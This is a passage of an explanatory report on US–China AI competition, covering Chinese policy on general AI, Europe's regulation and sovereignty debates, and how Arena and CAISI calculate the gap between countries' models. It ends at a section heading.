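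Chinese models were much stronger by October 2026, but the complaint about originality remained. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, said that China still had to catch up in high-end chips and fundamental AI architecture, and that it needed more homegrown breakthroughs. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, had said in an earlier interview that the country still lagged in original innovation. He considered Chinese models broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and the use of software tools. He added that self-reliance created extra work for developers, who had to adapt their models to the different software systems that Chinese chips often use.

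Both men's remarks appeared near the end of China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The headline and opening paragraphs covered the good news, including a performance gap of about 3 per cent. Zhang Yaqin, another Tsinghua academic, said in the article that the American lead had shrunk from two or three years to two or three months. This is consistent with what Tang Jie and Yu said, because a country can come close to the best models by improving known methods while its scientists still want to invent the next method themselves. They may also have practical reasons to stress the shortage of basic breakthroughs, which is a strong argument for more research funding.

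### Recovered greatness

In a different story, China once led the world in innovation, fell behind, and is now returning to its proper place. The State Council wrote in 2017 that AI should serve "the great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", a Party slogan for restoring the country's former strength and standing.

In *China's innovation surge is continuation of a long tradition*, Christopher Tang (2025) applies the idea to technology. Tang, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote the article for the opinion pages of China Daily, a state newspaper, which noted that the views were his own. He argues that Western writers who call Chinese companies copycats overlook China's history of invention, including papermaking, gunpowder and astronomical instruments. He describes the companies' imitation as a deliberate stage that let China build factories and expertise quickly,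 as Japan had done after the Second World War. In his view, the state then led the country past that stage, and China is now "setting the innovation pace".

The argument about imitation is reasonable and close to what Liang said about earlier economic conditions. The argument from history is weaker, because we can learn very little from inventions made many centuries ago about who will improve AI next year. DeepSeek is also an awkward example of state-led innovation, although Christopher Tang cites it as a sign of China's resilience. When the company became famous, it had no outside investors and its money came from High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund. Liang said he was trying to break a national habit.

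Both stories can lead readers to conclude that the state should spend more on science, whether they believe that China has regained its greatness or fear that it will always follow.

### One Chinese term with two translations

To be in the race that many Americans describe, China's leaders would have to want AGI, expect it fairly soon, and commit large resources to reaching it first. Public evidence that they want AGI has grown, though it depends partly on how one translates a single term. There is much less evidence for the other two conditions.

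One sentence in the 15th Five-Year Plan encourages work on AI agents, robots and similar technologies while, in Euclera's translation, "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The Chinese term for "general AI" is *tongyong rengong zhineng*, in which *tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose" and the rest means "artificial intelligence". It can therefore mean AGI in the American sense or a system that handles many kinds of task, as today's chatbots do.

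CSET's translators chose "general purpose AI" because Chinese writers usually use the term to mean broadly capable AI, not AI with human-like cognition. In the DigiChina forum, the writer Johanna Costigan reads the sentence the same way, while Triolo translates it as a call to explore "artificial general intelligence". The title of an online discussion went further, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, though the person who started it complained that the planners had given AGI less than half a sentence.

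Even the date of the first official mention of AGI is uncertain for this reason. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the new plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But the same Chinese words appear in the 2017 plan, in a passage about mathematical models and theory for data-driven general AI. If the term is translated as AGI in the 2026 plan, it should probably be translated that way in the 2017 plan too, which would make the goal nine years old. With the other translation, neither document contains a commitment to AGI.

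The ambiguity is smaller in business. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, used the English letters "AGI" in a Chinese sentence that called it a certainty. He added that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, so it is hard to read his remark as being about versatile chatbots.

### The case that China is not racing to AGI

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke made the best-known version of this case in The Wire China. They argued that most influential policy advisers in China were not convinced that AGI was near, and saw current methods as promising but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and there was no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

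Other evidence supports their view of the advisers. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) documents Chinese scientists' doubts about whether language models lead to general AI at all. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) reports that an expert from a leading Chinese university told a meeting in Tokyo that there was some interest in AGI, but that it did not drive Party policy or most investment. That is one unnamed person's opinion, although it fits the published documents.

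Costigan notes that the phrase about general AI appears in the five-year plan but not in the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for the year. She infers that officials regard general AI as a worthwhile long-term research goal but do not want companies to stake everything on it.

Chinese planners also want to connect data centres across the country and send work to those with spare capacity, whereas a crash programme would probably gather the best chips in one or a few places to train a giant model. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that the planners' aim is to waste less of the hardware China already has. In the five-year plan, the government promises small companies cheaper computing. For ultra-large AI clusters, it orders only feasibility studies.

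However, Chinese companies could race to build AGI without a central project, as American companies have done mainly with private money. A government that doubts language models could also still have a strong interest in AGI and fund several other routes to it.

### The case that China is racing

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, makes the most detailed case that Beijing does want AGI. It argues that a government with that goal has good reason to promote both applications and frontier research, because widespread use brings in revenue and political support, while frontier research gives China control over the technology. If this is right, the space that Chinese plans devote to hospitals and farms does not show that planners are indifferent to AGI.

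The article then traces official support from 2020, when the city of Beijing and the national science ministry backed the new institute that Zhu directs. In 2023 the city adopted measures that included data, computing power and research funding for "new paths toward AGI". Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024, and Shanghai launched a programme in April 2025. That same month, Xi urged the Politburo to seize the opportunity and win the advantage in AI.

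National leaders had shown some interest before then. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* reports that the published summary of a Politburo meeting first promoted general AI in April 2023. In the relevant sentence, which ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance* translates in full, the Politburo asked officials to pay attention to general AI's development, foster innovation and prioritize preventing risks. In March 2024 the state newspaper Global Times reported a national political adviser's hopes for a Chinese path to general AI and called the technology a "strategic high ground" in global competition.

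This is good evidence that parts of the Chinese state want general AI and fund research on it, but weaker evidence of a race. The Jamestown Foundation treats the AI+ targets as a form of AGI policy, but the State Council's targets cover smart devices and agents, which can spread widely without reaching AGI. Local programmes may also reflect fashion. When Hine and Floridi compared local AI plans with a national action plan from 2017, they found more than 400 similar passages, and some cities had copied whole sections. They suspected that some local governments were mainly displaying loyalty to the Party. That explanation fits Beijing's institute less well, because the city helped found it three years before the Politburo's statement.

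Yet that institute is building something different from what most American companies call AGI. Its best-known creation is Tong Tong, a virtual child who learned to handle toys, then did chores in a simulated apartment and later went to a virtual kindergarten. Zhu calls her the first AGI agent. In remarks reproduced in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he dismisses most company executives who talk about AGI as entrepreneurs using the word to raise money. He also rejects the cliché that America pursues AGI while China merely applies AI.

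Companies state the clearest ambitions. "Our destination is AGI," DeepSeek's founder, Liang, said in 2024, and he told investors the same thing two years later. The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances* reported in May 2026 that he would put frontier research ahead of revenue. According to Sinocism (2026), DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan in its first outside funding round, including 1 billion from the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. The state therefore owns part of a company that openly seeks AGI, but it supplied only about 2 per cent of the new money. Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself, and the internet company Tencent put in 10 billion.

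The evidence best fits a middle position. Some of China's strongest companies are trying to build AGI, and the state tolerates this, supports related research and has begun to invest, but it has not told the country to get there first. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote before the 15th Five-Year Plan, but its one sentence on exploring pathways for general AI does not overturn their argument. As late as October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The "yet" matters because official interest has kept growing since 2023.

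### What public documents cannot reveal

Published plans are written for officials, companies and foreign governments. They do not show what Xi privately believes about AGI, whether the armed forces have a secret programme, or how companies such as Alibaba divide their chips between frontier research and serving customers. Geopolitechs observes that Chinese officials tend to make cautious statements and discuss AGI as a concept much less than Americans do, and that foreigners fill the gap with guesses, sometimes about a hidden Manhattan Project. Company statements are also limited evidence, because they often express one executive's opinion and people in the same company may disagree about what AGI means.

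This caution is therefore weak evidence in either direction. The original Manhattan Project was secret, so the lack of an announcement does not rule out a Chinese equivalent. A very large project would need many chips, engineers and power connections. Outsiders would probably notice some of these, but they might not be able to tell whether a new data centre was training one giant model or serving millions of users.

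Some of the most detailed evidence about Liang's recent thinking comes from a leaked document, presented as the transcript of his long meeting with investors, that began to circulate online in July 2026. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* published selections, including passages on the route to AGI and the shortage of compute, and the state-owned outlet Yicai reported that DeepSeek put AGI before profit. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek told prospective investors it was suspending its second funding round, days after remarks on competition with America that were widely attributed to Liang spread online. The publicity may have caused the pause, but the timing alone does not establish that.

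## Europe: regulation, lost ground and technological sovereignty

The American and Chinese governments both present their countries as present or future leaders in AI. Europeans are less sure of their position and tell three main stories about it. In the first, the European Union protects people's rights while others rush ahead. In the second, its own regulation has left it unable to compete. In the third, Europe depends on foreign technology, most of it American, and should build its own. European officials often tell all three, although the first is a reason to keep the rules, the second to loosen them and the third to spend public money on chips and data centres.

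### Europe as the guardian of rights

The main text of the first story is the AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024. The Act is meant to promote "human centric and trustworthy" AI in accordance with "Union values" (European Parliament and Council, 2024). It also has a commercial purpose, which is to create one set of rules for the European market.

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, requires openness about some others, and leaves the rest alone. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, including frontier models. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, describes it as the world's first legal framework for AI and says it positions Europe to play a leading role globally, a role that on this view does not require building the best model.

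The most detailed defence of the European approach is *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* by Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School (Bradford, 2024). According to Bradford, Americans worry that governments do not understand technology well enough to regulate it, while Europeans worry that technology companies do not understand how their products affect rights and democracy. European politicians largely share this second concern. The European Parliament passed the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest online platforms, by 588 votes to 11.

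The Commission also argues that strict rules are good for business, because people will not use AI they distrust. Bradford offers an example from privacy. In 2021 Apple began asking iPhone users whether they wanted apps to track them. The change cost Meta billions of dollars a year in advertising revenue, while Apple's own rose sharply. A company can evidently profit from protecting privacy, but Apple is an American giant and acted partly for its own commercial reasons.

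Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise a study of 302 responses to the draft AI Act, in which companies, campaigners and other groups framed their concerns about AI in conflicting ways, and some disagreed with lawmakers about the best form of legal oversight.

### Europe as the laggard

Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars review each other's work, describes a growing consensus among technology commentators that the EU leads in only one digital sector, regulation. Bradford cites a 2020 estimate that European companies made up less than 4 per cent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, compared with 73 per cent for American companies. In a 2023 ranking of the 20 largest technology companies, three were based in the EU and eleven in the United States.

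Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, wrote the most influential version of this story in *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a September 2024 report for the European Commission. He warned that only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European and called for an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year. He also complained that the EU claimed to favour innovation while adding regulatory burdens that were especially costly for small companies.

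That complaint, which politicians who want fewer rules often cite, was only part of Draghi's diagnosis. He also blamed a divided market, a shortage of risk capital, and universities and companies that fail to turn research into products. American critics tend to repeat only the complaint about rules. Vice President JD Vance, for example, told the EU that its regulations had made it late to the AI race, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*

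### Did regulation cause the lag?

Bradford's best argument is that European digital law was still fairly light when Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, yet Europe produced no equivalent of either in those years. The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 protected websites from liability for what their users posted, much as American law did. The EU's 1995 privacy law was weaker than its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016. The Commission did not open its first antitrust investigation into Google until 2010.

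Some legal scholars argue that European law was too strict. Anupam Chander argues that strict privacy rules held back European internet start-ups, while the absence of such rules helped Silicon Valley. Tal Zarsky suggests that the world might not have had Facebook, Gmail or Amazon if the 1995 privacy law had applied everywhere. They may be right about companies that depend on personal data. But Apple and Microsoft date from the 1970s, so Europe already lacked the largest personal computing companies before it had any of these laws.

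The AI Act entered into force only in August 2024, so it cannot have caused a lag that already existed, though it could make catching up harder now.

Bradford also points out that European regulators have mainly pursued large American companies, which have kept innovating. This argument is weaker because Google can afford hundreds of lawyers, so its continued innovation is little evidence of whether a new company in Lisbon can afford the lawyers it needs.

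### Four other explanations

Bradford attributes the gap mainly to four other differences between Europe and the United States.

The EU market is divided by 24 official languages and 27 national legal systems. Amazon could begin by selling English-language books across the whole United States, while a European bookseller would have needed different stock for each country. In a 2019 survey, more than 60 per cent of European businesses called value-added tax procedures a significant obstacle to trading across the EU. In 2015, only 4 per cent of the digital services that people in the EU used came from another member state. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU commissioner for digital policy, said in 2020 that Europe had no Facebook or Tencent partly because it "never gave European businesses a full single market". AI companies face the same problem in health care, where countries lack common standards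 for data quality and electronic records.

European start-ups have too little risk capital. They have relied more on banks, which dislike risky ventures, and less on venture capital funds. They can often raise their first money at home, but in the late rounds, when a company needs large sums to grow, European venture funding drops by about half relative to American funding. This matters a great deal for developers of frontier models, who need expensive compute before they earn much.

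Harsh bankruptcy laws reduce the number of start-ups. Most start-ups fail, and people who expect a failed company to ruin them have good reason to choose a safer job.

Bradford finds that the EU has no active policy for attracting foreign technology workers, whereas the United States has relied on them to build much of its technology industry.

Together these explanations are convincing, but Bradford concedes that it is hard to measure how much each contributes, so it is equally hard to show that digital regulation contributes nothing. The first explanation, a divided market, is also partly about regulation, since Bradford's examples include French rules on software updates and national levies on video services. Rules therefore do hurt European companies, but often because they differ from country to country.

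Bradford argues that laws such as the GDPR and the AI Act can help companies, because the likely alternative to one European law is 27 national ones. A single law helps only if countries apply it in the same way. Bradford acknowledges that they often do not, and in 2022 the Commission took eleven countries to court for failing to fully implement the EU's copyright rules.

### Why compliance costs still matter

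The same article contains the best evidence against Bradford's broader conclusion. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues studied the apps in Google's store after the GDPR took effect in 2018. They estimated that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. They concluded that its privacy benefits came at "substantial costs in foregone innovation". Bradford replies that some of the missing apps may have been copies of others, which is fair, but a loss of this size probably included some useful products.

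James Bessen and colleagues surveyed small AI companies and found that the GDPR could hurt them early on. A new company has few customers and therefore little data of its own, so it must get data from others, which the GDPR made more expensive. The GDPR also cost the 500 largest American companies about $16 million each on average, but they could spread this over far more sales. The GDPR was aimed at powerful companies, but it may thus have protected them from smaller rivals.

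Regulation can also push companies to innovate. According to the *Porter hypothesis*, named after the economist Michael Porter, a strict rule may force a company to redesign its product, and the improvement may earn more than the rule costs. This is most likely when customers value the change and the company can afford the redesign. Bradford cites research suggesting that regulation often reduces innovation at first and may increase it later, but a start-up with six months of cash could run out of money before it benefits.

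This evidence supports the view that regulation has probably hindered some of the small companies that might have reduced Europe's lag in technology, but did not create that lag. The studies measured apps and data costs under a privacy law, so they cannot be used to estimate how many frontier models Europe would have built under lighter rules.

### The AI Act after the delays

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral and the Dutch machine maker ASML, called for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. On 19 November the European Commission published its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the Act. An "omnibus" is a law that changes several others at once. The European Parliament approved an amended version in June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's briefing *EU AI Omnibus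 enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, shows where the main rules now stand:

| Rules | Original start | Start after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on harmful uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
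| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as machinery | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The EU therefore delayed the rules for companies that use AI in sensitive settings but not the rules for companies that build frontier models. It began enforcing the frontier model rules in August 2026. Even if strict rules are the reason Europe has so few frontier models, the omnibus is unlikely to change much.

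The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledges that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected". It attributes this to delays with technical standards and national authorities, not to the protections themselves. Companies that follow the standards can presume that they are obeying the law. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first one in October 2026. Until then, companies had to prepare for legal duties without instructions for meeting them, which fits Bradford's view that complexity does more harm than strictness.

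Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has only given itself more time. This is largely right about the central duties, which will still apply, only later. But lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems count as high-risk. They softened the duty to train staff in AI and extended some relief for small and medium-sized companies to slightly larger ones. They tightened the Act in one respect, by banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

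### Europe as a dependant

The third story is about Europe's dependence on foreign technology. Draghi reported that the largest European cloud company had only about 2 per cent of the EU market. He thought it was too late to build rivals to the big American cloud providers, but wanted Europe to keep enough capacity of its own for sensitive data. *Technological sovereignty* in this sense requires Europe to be self-sufficient only in technology it cannot safely lose access to.

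In its *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025, the European Commission planned at least 13 "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to public supercomputers, and up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. It hoped to raise €20 billion for the gigafactories and to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The plan addresses a shortage of compute, but Europe would still depend on American designers such as Nvidia for the most suitable chips.

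Europe's strongest position is further back in the supply chain, in chipmaking equipment. ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Nvidia's best processors, and therefore most American frontier models, depend on these machines. But they contain American parts, which gives the US government influence over where ASML can sell them. The monopoly also does not provide Europe with cloud services or AI models.

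Europe is far behind the United States and China in AI models. Stanford's 2025 *AI Index* counted 40 notable models from American organisations in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. Private investors put $4.5 billion into AI companies in the United Kingdom that year, more than in any EU country but only about 4% of the American total. Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the EU's best-known developer of general-purpose models and releases many of them with open weights. In March 2026 its best model was still well behind the leaders on the Arena.

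In September 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, in a funding round that valued the company at €11.7 billion. Supporters of sovereignty could see the deal as the beginnings of a European supply chain. It also illustrates Draghi's point about capital, since Europe's leading AI developer got most of the round's money from an industrial company rather than a European venture fund.

### Europe as a spectator

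Lambach and colleagues describe the United States and China as rival great powers and the EU as "a lower-tier observer and participant". They add that the EU offers a more cooperative vision of AI, but that few other powers have responded to it. The Chinese policy documents they read seldom mention the EU, and then usually in connection with standards or ethics. The study does not test whether this image affects how people judge European technology, though it could in several ways.

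When AI progress is framed as a race between the United States and China, evaluators need results from only those two countries. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, so its estimate of an eight-month gap has no European counterpart. Readers may then assume that Europe has nothing worth measuring. If they judge the race by the best general-purpose model, they will also overlook ASML, without which neither the American leaders nor their closest rivals would have the chips they use now.

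Europe's position can also look noticeably better or worse depending on whether Britain is included. Of the 14 European companies that Bradford found among the world's 100 most valuable private start-ups in January 2024, six were British and therefore outside the EU. A count by the owner's nationality credits Google DeepMind's models to the United States, although the company has its headquarters in London.

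Treating the EU as a spectator or referee can also flatter it, because people may then judge it by the laws it passes and not ask whether its companies and hospitals use AI well. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 13.5 per cent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2024 and 20 per cent did in 2025. Neither a ranking of frontier models nor a list of new regulations would show this rapid growth from a low base.

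## How the gap between countries' AI models is calculated

In spring 2026, Stanford HAI called the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", while CAISI put it at about eight months. Both calculations were correct, but they compared different pairs of models on different measures. Stanford HAI reported the gap as a percentage, and CAISI reported it as a length of time.

### Arena scores

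Stanford HAI took its figures from the voting website Arena, which shows visitors two answers at a time. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and votes cast with the names visible do not count towards the ranking.

The site's operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. They choose the scores that make the actual votes most likely. They first used the Elo system from chess, which gives recent games more weight. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), by LMSYS, the group that launched the site, explains that they switched because this weighting suits a chess player who improves, but most AI models stay the same after release.

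The difference between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. The formula uses a base of 10 and a scale of 400, constants that realcwl, a personal blog, sets out in its account of the method:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

In March 2026, the best American model on the Arena was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 1,503 points. The best Chinese one was Dola-Seed 2.0, from the internet company ByteDance, with 1,464. The difference was 39 points:

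1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

If people compared the two models 100 times, Claude Opus 4.6 would be expected to score about 56 and Dola-Seed 2.0 about 44. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win for each side, so a score of 56 could come from 46 wins, 34 losses and 20 ties.

### Why "2.7 per cent" means little

Stanford HAI also expressed the 39 points as a lead of 2.7 per cent, which is 39 divided by 1,464. This percentage depends on where the Arena's scale starts, and its operators chose the starting point for appearance. Arena explains that they multiply the raw scores by 400 and add 1,000 so that the results look like chess ratings, and calls the change "purely cosmetic". Adding a different number would change the percentage but not the prediction:

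| Scores | Difference | Difference as a percentage | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 503 and 464 (without the added 1,000) | 39 points | 8.4% | 56% |
| 1,503 and 1,464 (as published) | 39 points | 2.7% | 56% |
| 2,503 and 2,464 (with another 1,000) | 39 points | 1.6% | 56% |

Expressing the gap between two models' scores as a percentage is misleading when the scale's zero point is arbitrary. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. Stanford HAI's chapter also gives two percentages for the best closed model's 49-point lead over the best open-weight one, 3.3 per cent in one place and 3.4 per cent in another, apparently because the first calculation divides by the higher score and the second by the lower.

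The percentage still spread quickly. Fortune reported that the American model led by "just 2.7%". The Next Web (2026) wrote that the gap had "collapsed" to 2.7 per cent, and compared this with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in 2023. Those older figures were differences in test results, so the comparison mixes two units. Comparing Arena scores over time avoids this problem and still shows that the lead shrank a great deal. In May 2026, Arena (2026) put the gap at 29 points, down from 278 three years earlier. The leading American model's expected win rate therefore fell from about 83 to 54 per cent.

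A win rate of 56 per cent is a small lead, so Stanford HAI had some reason to call the gap closed. But the win rate measures which model's answers visitors prefer. If both models answer an ordinary request well, the votes will split almost evenly, even if one model is much better at work that few visitors ask for or know how to judge.

There are also doubts about the ranking itself, several of which Stanford HAI reported in the same chapter. Developers can test unreleased versions on the Arena under codenames and then publish the one that does best. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, who found that extra Arena data can improve a model's results on tests derived from the Arena, so a high rank may partly reflect practice on Arena data. The Arena also earns money by selling evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. Stanford HAI and Arena disagree about which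 country's models have ranked first. Stanford HAI wrote that American and Chinese models had "traded places" at the top several times since early 2025, while Arena stated that the United States had never lost first place.

### Item response theory

CAISI gave the models tasks with checkable answers and combined the results using a method inspired by *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams. The theory estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together, so nobody has to decide beforehand which questions are hard. Students get more credit for solving a question that most others fail than for solving an easy one.

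CAISI used the simplest version. Each model has an ability θ (theta), each task has a difficulty δ (delta), and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If a model's ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), its chance of success is 50 per cent. The formula is easier to use with odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure and equal e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels out the difficulty, so the ratio of their odds is the same on every task.

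CAISI then converted the abilities into points, with every additional 200 points tripling a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro received 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 received 1,260. The difference of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 12 times DeepSeek's odds (3 to the power of 2.3). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published two months later, describes the scale as tenfold odds for every 400 points, which would make the advantage about 14 times. The threefold figure was probably rounded.

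When one model's odds of solving a task are twelve times another's, the difference in probability depends on the weaker model's chance of solving it. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance, GPT-5.5 has about a 92 per cent chance. If DeepSeek's chance is 10 per cent, GPT-5.5's is about 57 per cent, and if DeepSeek's is 90 per cent, GPT-5.5's is about 99 per cent. In its caption to a later CAISI chart, the technology news site The Decoder wrongly described a tenfold increase in odds as a tenfold increase in probability.

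### The test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI reported scores on nine benchmarks in five domains. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the American model in Stanford HAI's comparison.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
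| Software engineering | PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience (olympiad and research problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
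| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All domains | CAISI's points | 1,260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro came within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine tests. Most of the measured gap comes from the other three (the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2), where DeepSeek was 33 to 39 points behind. The mathematics tests add little because all three models got nearly everything right, which leaves little room to measure a difference between them.

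The twelvefold advantage applies to single tasks and is smaller in total scores. On ARC-AGI-2, for instance, the scores are 79 per cent and 46 per cent, which makes the stronger model's odds of success only about 4.4 times higher. This is partly because a benchmark mixes easy tasks that both models solve with very hard ones that both fail. The statistical model also uses one number for the whole difference between two systems, although the difference varies by type of work.

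The choice of American model matters just as much. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 460 points behind GPT-5.5 but 199 behind Claude Opus 4.6, which gives Opus about three times DeepSeek's odds of success. If CAISI had used Opus 4.6 for its comparison, as Stanford HAI did, its gap in points would have been less than half as large.

### Two months or eight

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. But it also calculated that, based on DeepSeek's own published results, the model would be on par with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

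In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek estimated that the model trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months" on reasoning tests. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, considered this broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead.

DeepSeek's main table lists 22 benchmarks, and only two, GPQA-Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified, are among CAISI's nine. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best score on three of the 22, all in competitive programming or mathematics. The table does not include the hacking challenges, PortBench or ARC-AGI-2, the three tests on which CAISI found the model far behind. DeepSeek could not have run PortBench, because CAISI built it and has not published it.

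CAISI describes two benchmarks, PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, as *held-out*, meaning that their questions are not public and models cannot have trained on them. The semi-private tasks fit this definition slightly less well, because a few outside organisations may have seen them. Public questions can end up in training data, and developers can also train models on similar ones, so a model that does well on public tests and badly on held-out tests may be less capable than it looks.

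That may have happened here, but the scores do not prove it. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking challenges, which CAISI does not list as held-out, so the model may simply be weaker at hacking, translating programs and solving abstract puzzles. CAISI would need public and secret questions of the same kind and difficulty to tell the two explanations apart.

Even on the same test, the gap depends on how the tester runs it. On SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6 per cent for its own model and 80.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, while CAISI measured 74 and 79. CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and the amount of text a model may process. CAISI capped the text at 500,000 weighted tokens (pieces of words) per task, while DeepSeek allowed up to 500 steps within its own test software.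 CAISI also found that leaving out a prompt supplied by Z.ai, a Beijing company, lowered the mathematics scores of its GLM-5.2 model by 5 to 10 per cent.

Evaluators also choose the language of the test. DeepSeek had people compare its model with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 professional tasks in Chinese, without knowing which model was which. They judged DeepSeek's answer at least as good 63 per cent of the time. DeepSeek designed the tasks, so the result needs an independent check, but a Chinese law firm might learn more from it than from PortBench.

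### Backward-looking and forward-looking lag

Most people find "eight months" easier to understand than "460 points", but a gap in months can mean two things. The *backward-looking lag* is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. CAISI's eight months is a lag of this kind. The *forward-looking lag* is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level.

The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal only if both sides improve at the same steady pace. Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead and gains 20 points a year, while the follower gains 10. The leader was at the follower's current level six months ago, so the backward-looking lag is six months. The follower will need a year to reach the leader's current level, so the forward-looking lag is twelve months. If the follower improves faster than the leader, the forward-looking lag is shorter.

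The backward-looking lag can be calculated from past results once someone has chosen the tests. The forward-looking lag is a forecast that depends on how much compute, talent and money the follower will have. It is closer to what a government wants to know when it asks how much time it has.

Converting points to months requires an estimate of the pace of progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found that the frontier advanced by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a likely range of 0.45 to 0.67, and that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another. Dividing 0.2 by 0.55 gives a spread of a little over four months, and using the likely range for the pace gives between three and a half and five and a half months.

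The same arithmetic roughly shows how precise CAISI's figure is. If the American frontier rose by 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, it gained almost 60 points a month. The 28-point uncertainty in DeepSeek's score therefore corresponds to about half a month in either direction. The choice of tests changed the estimated gap by six months, so CAISI's error bars cover only a small part of the real uncertainty.

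### Kimi K3

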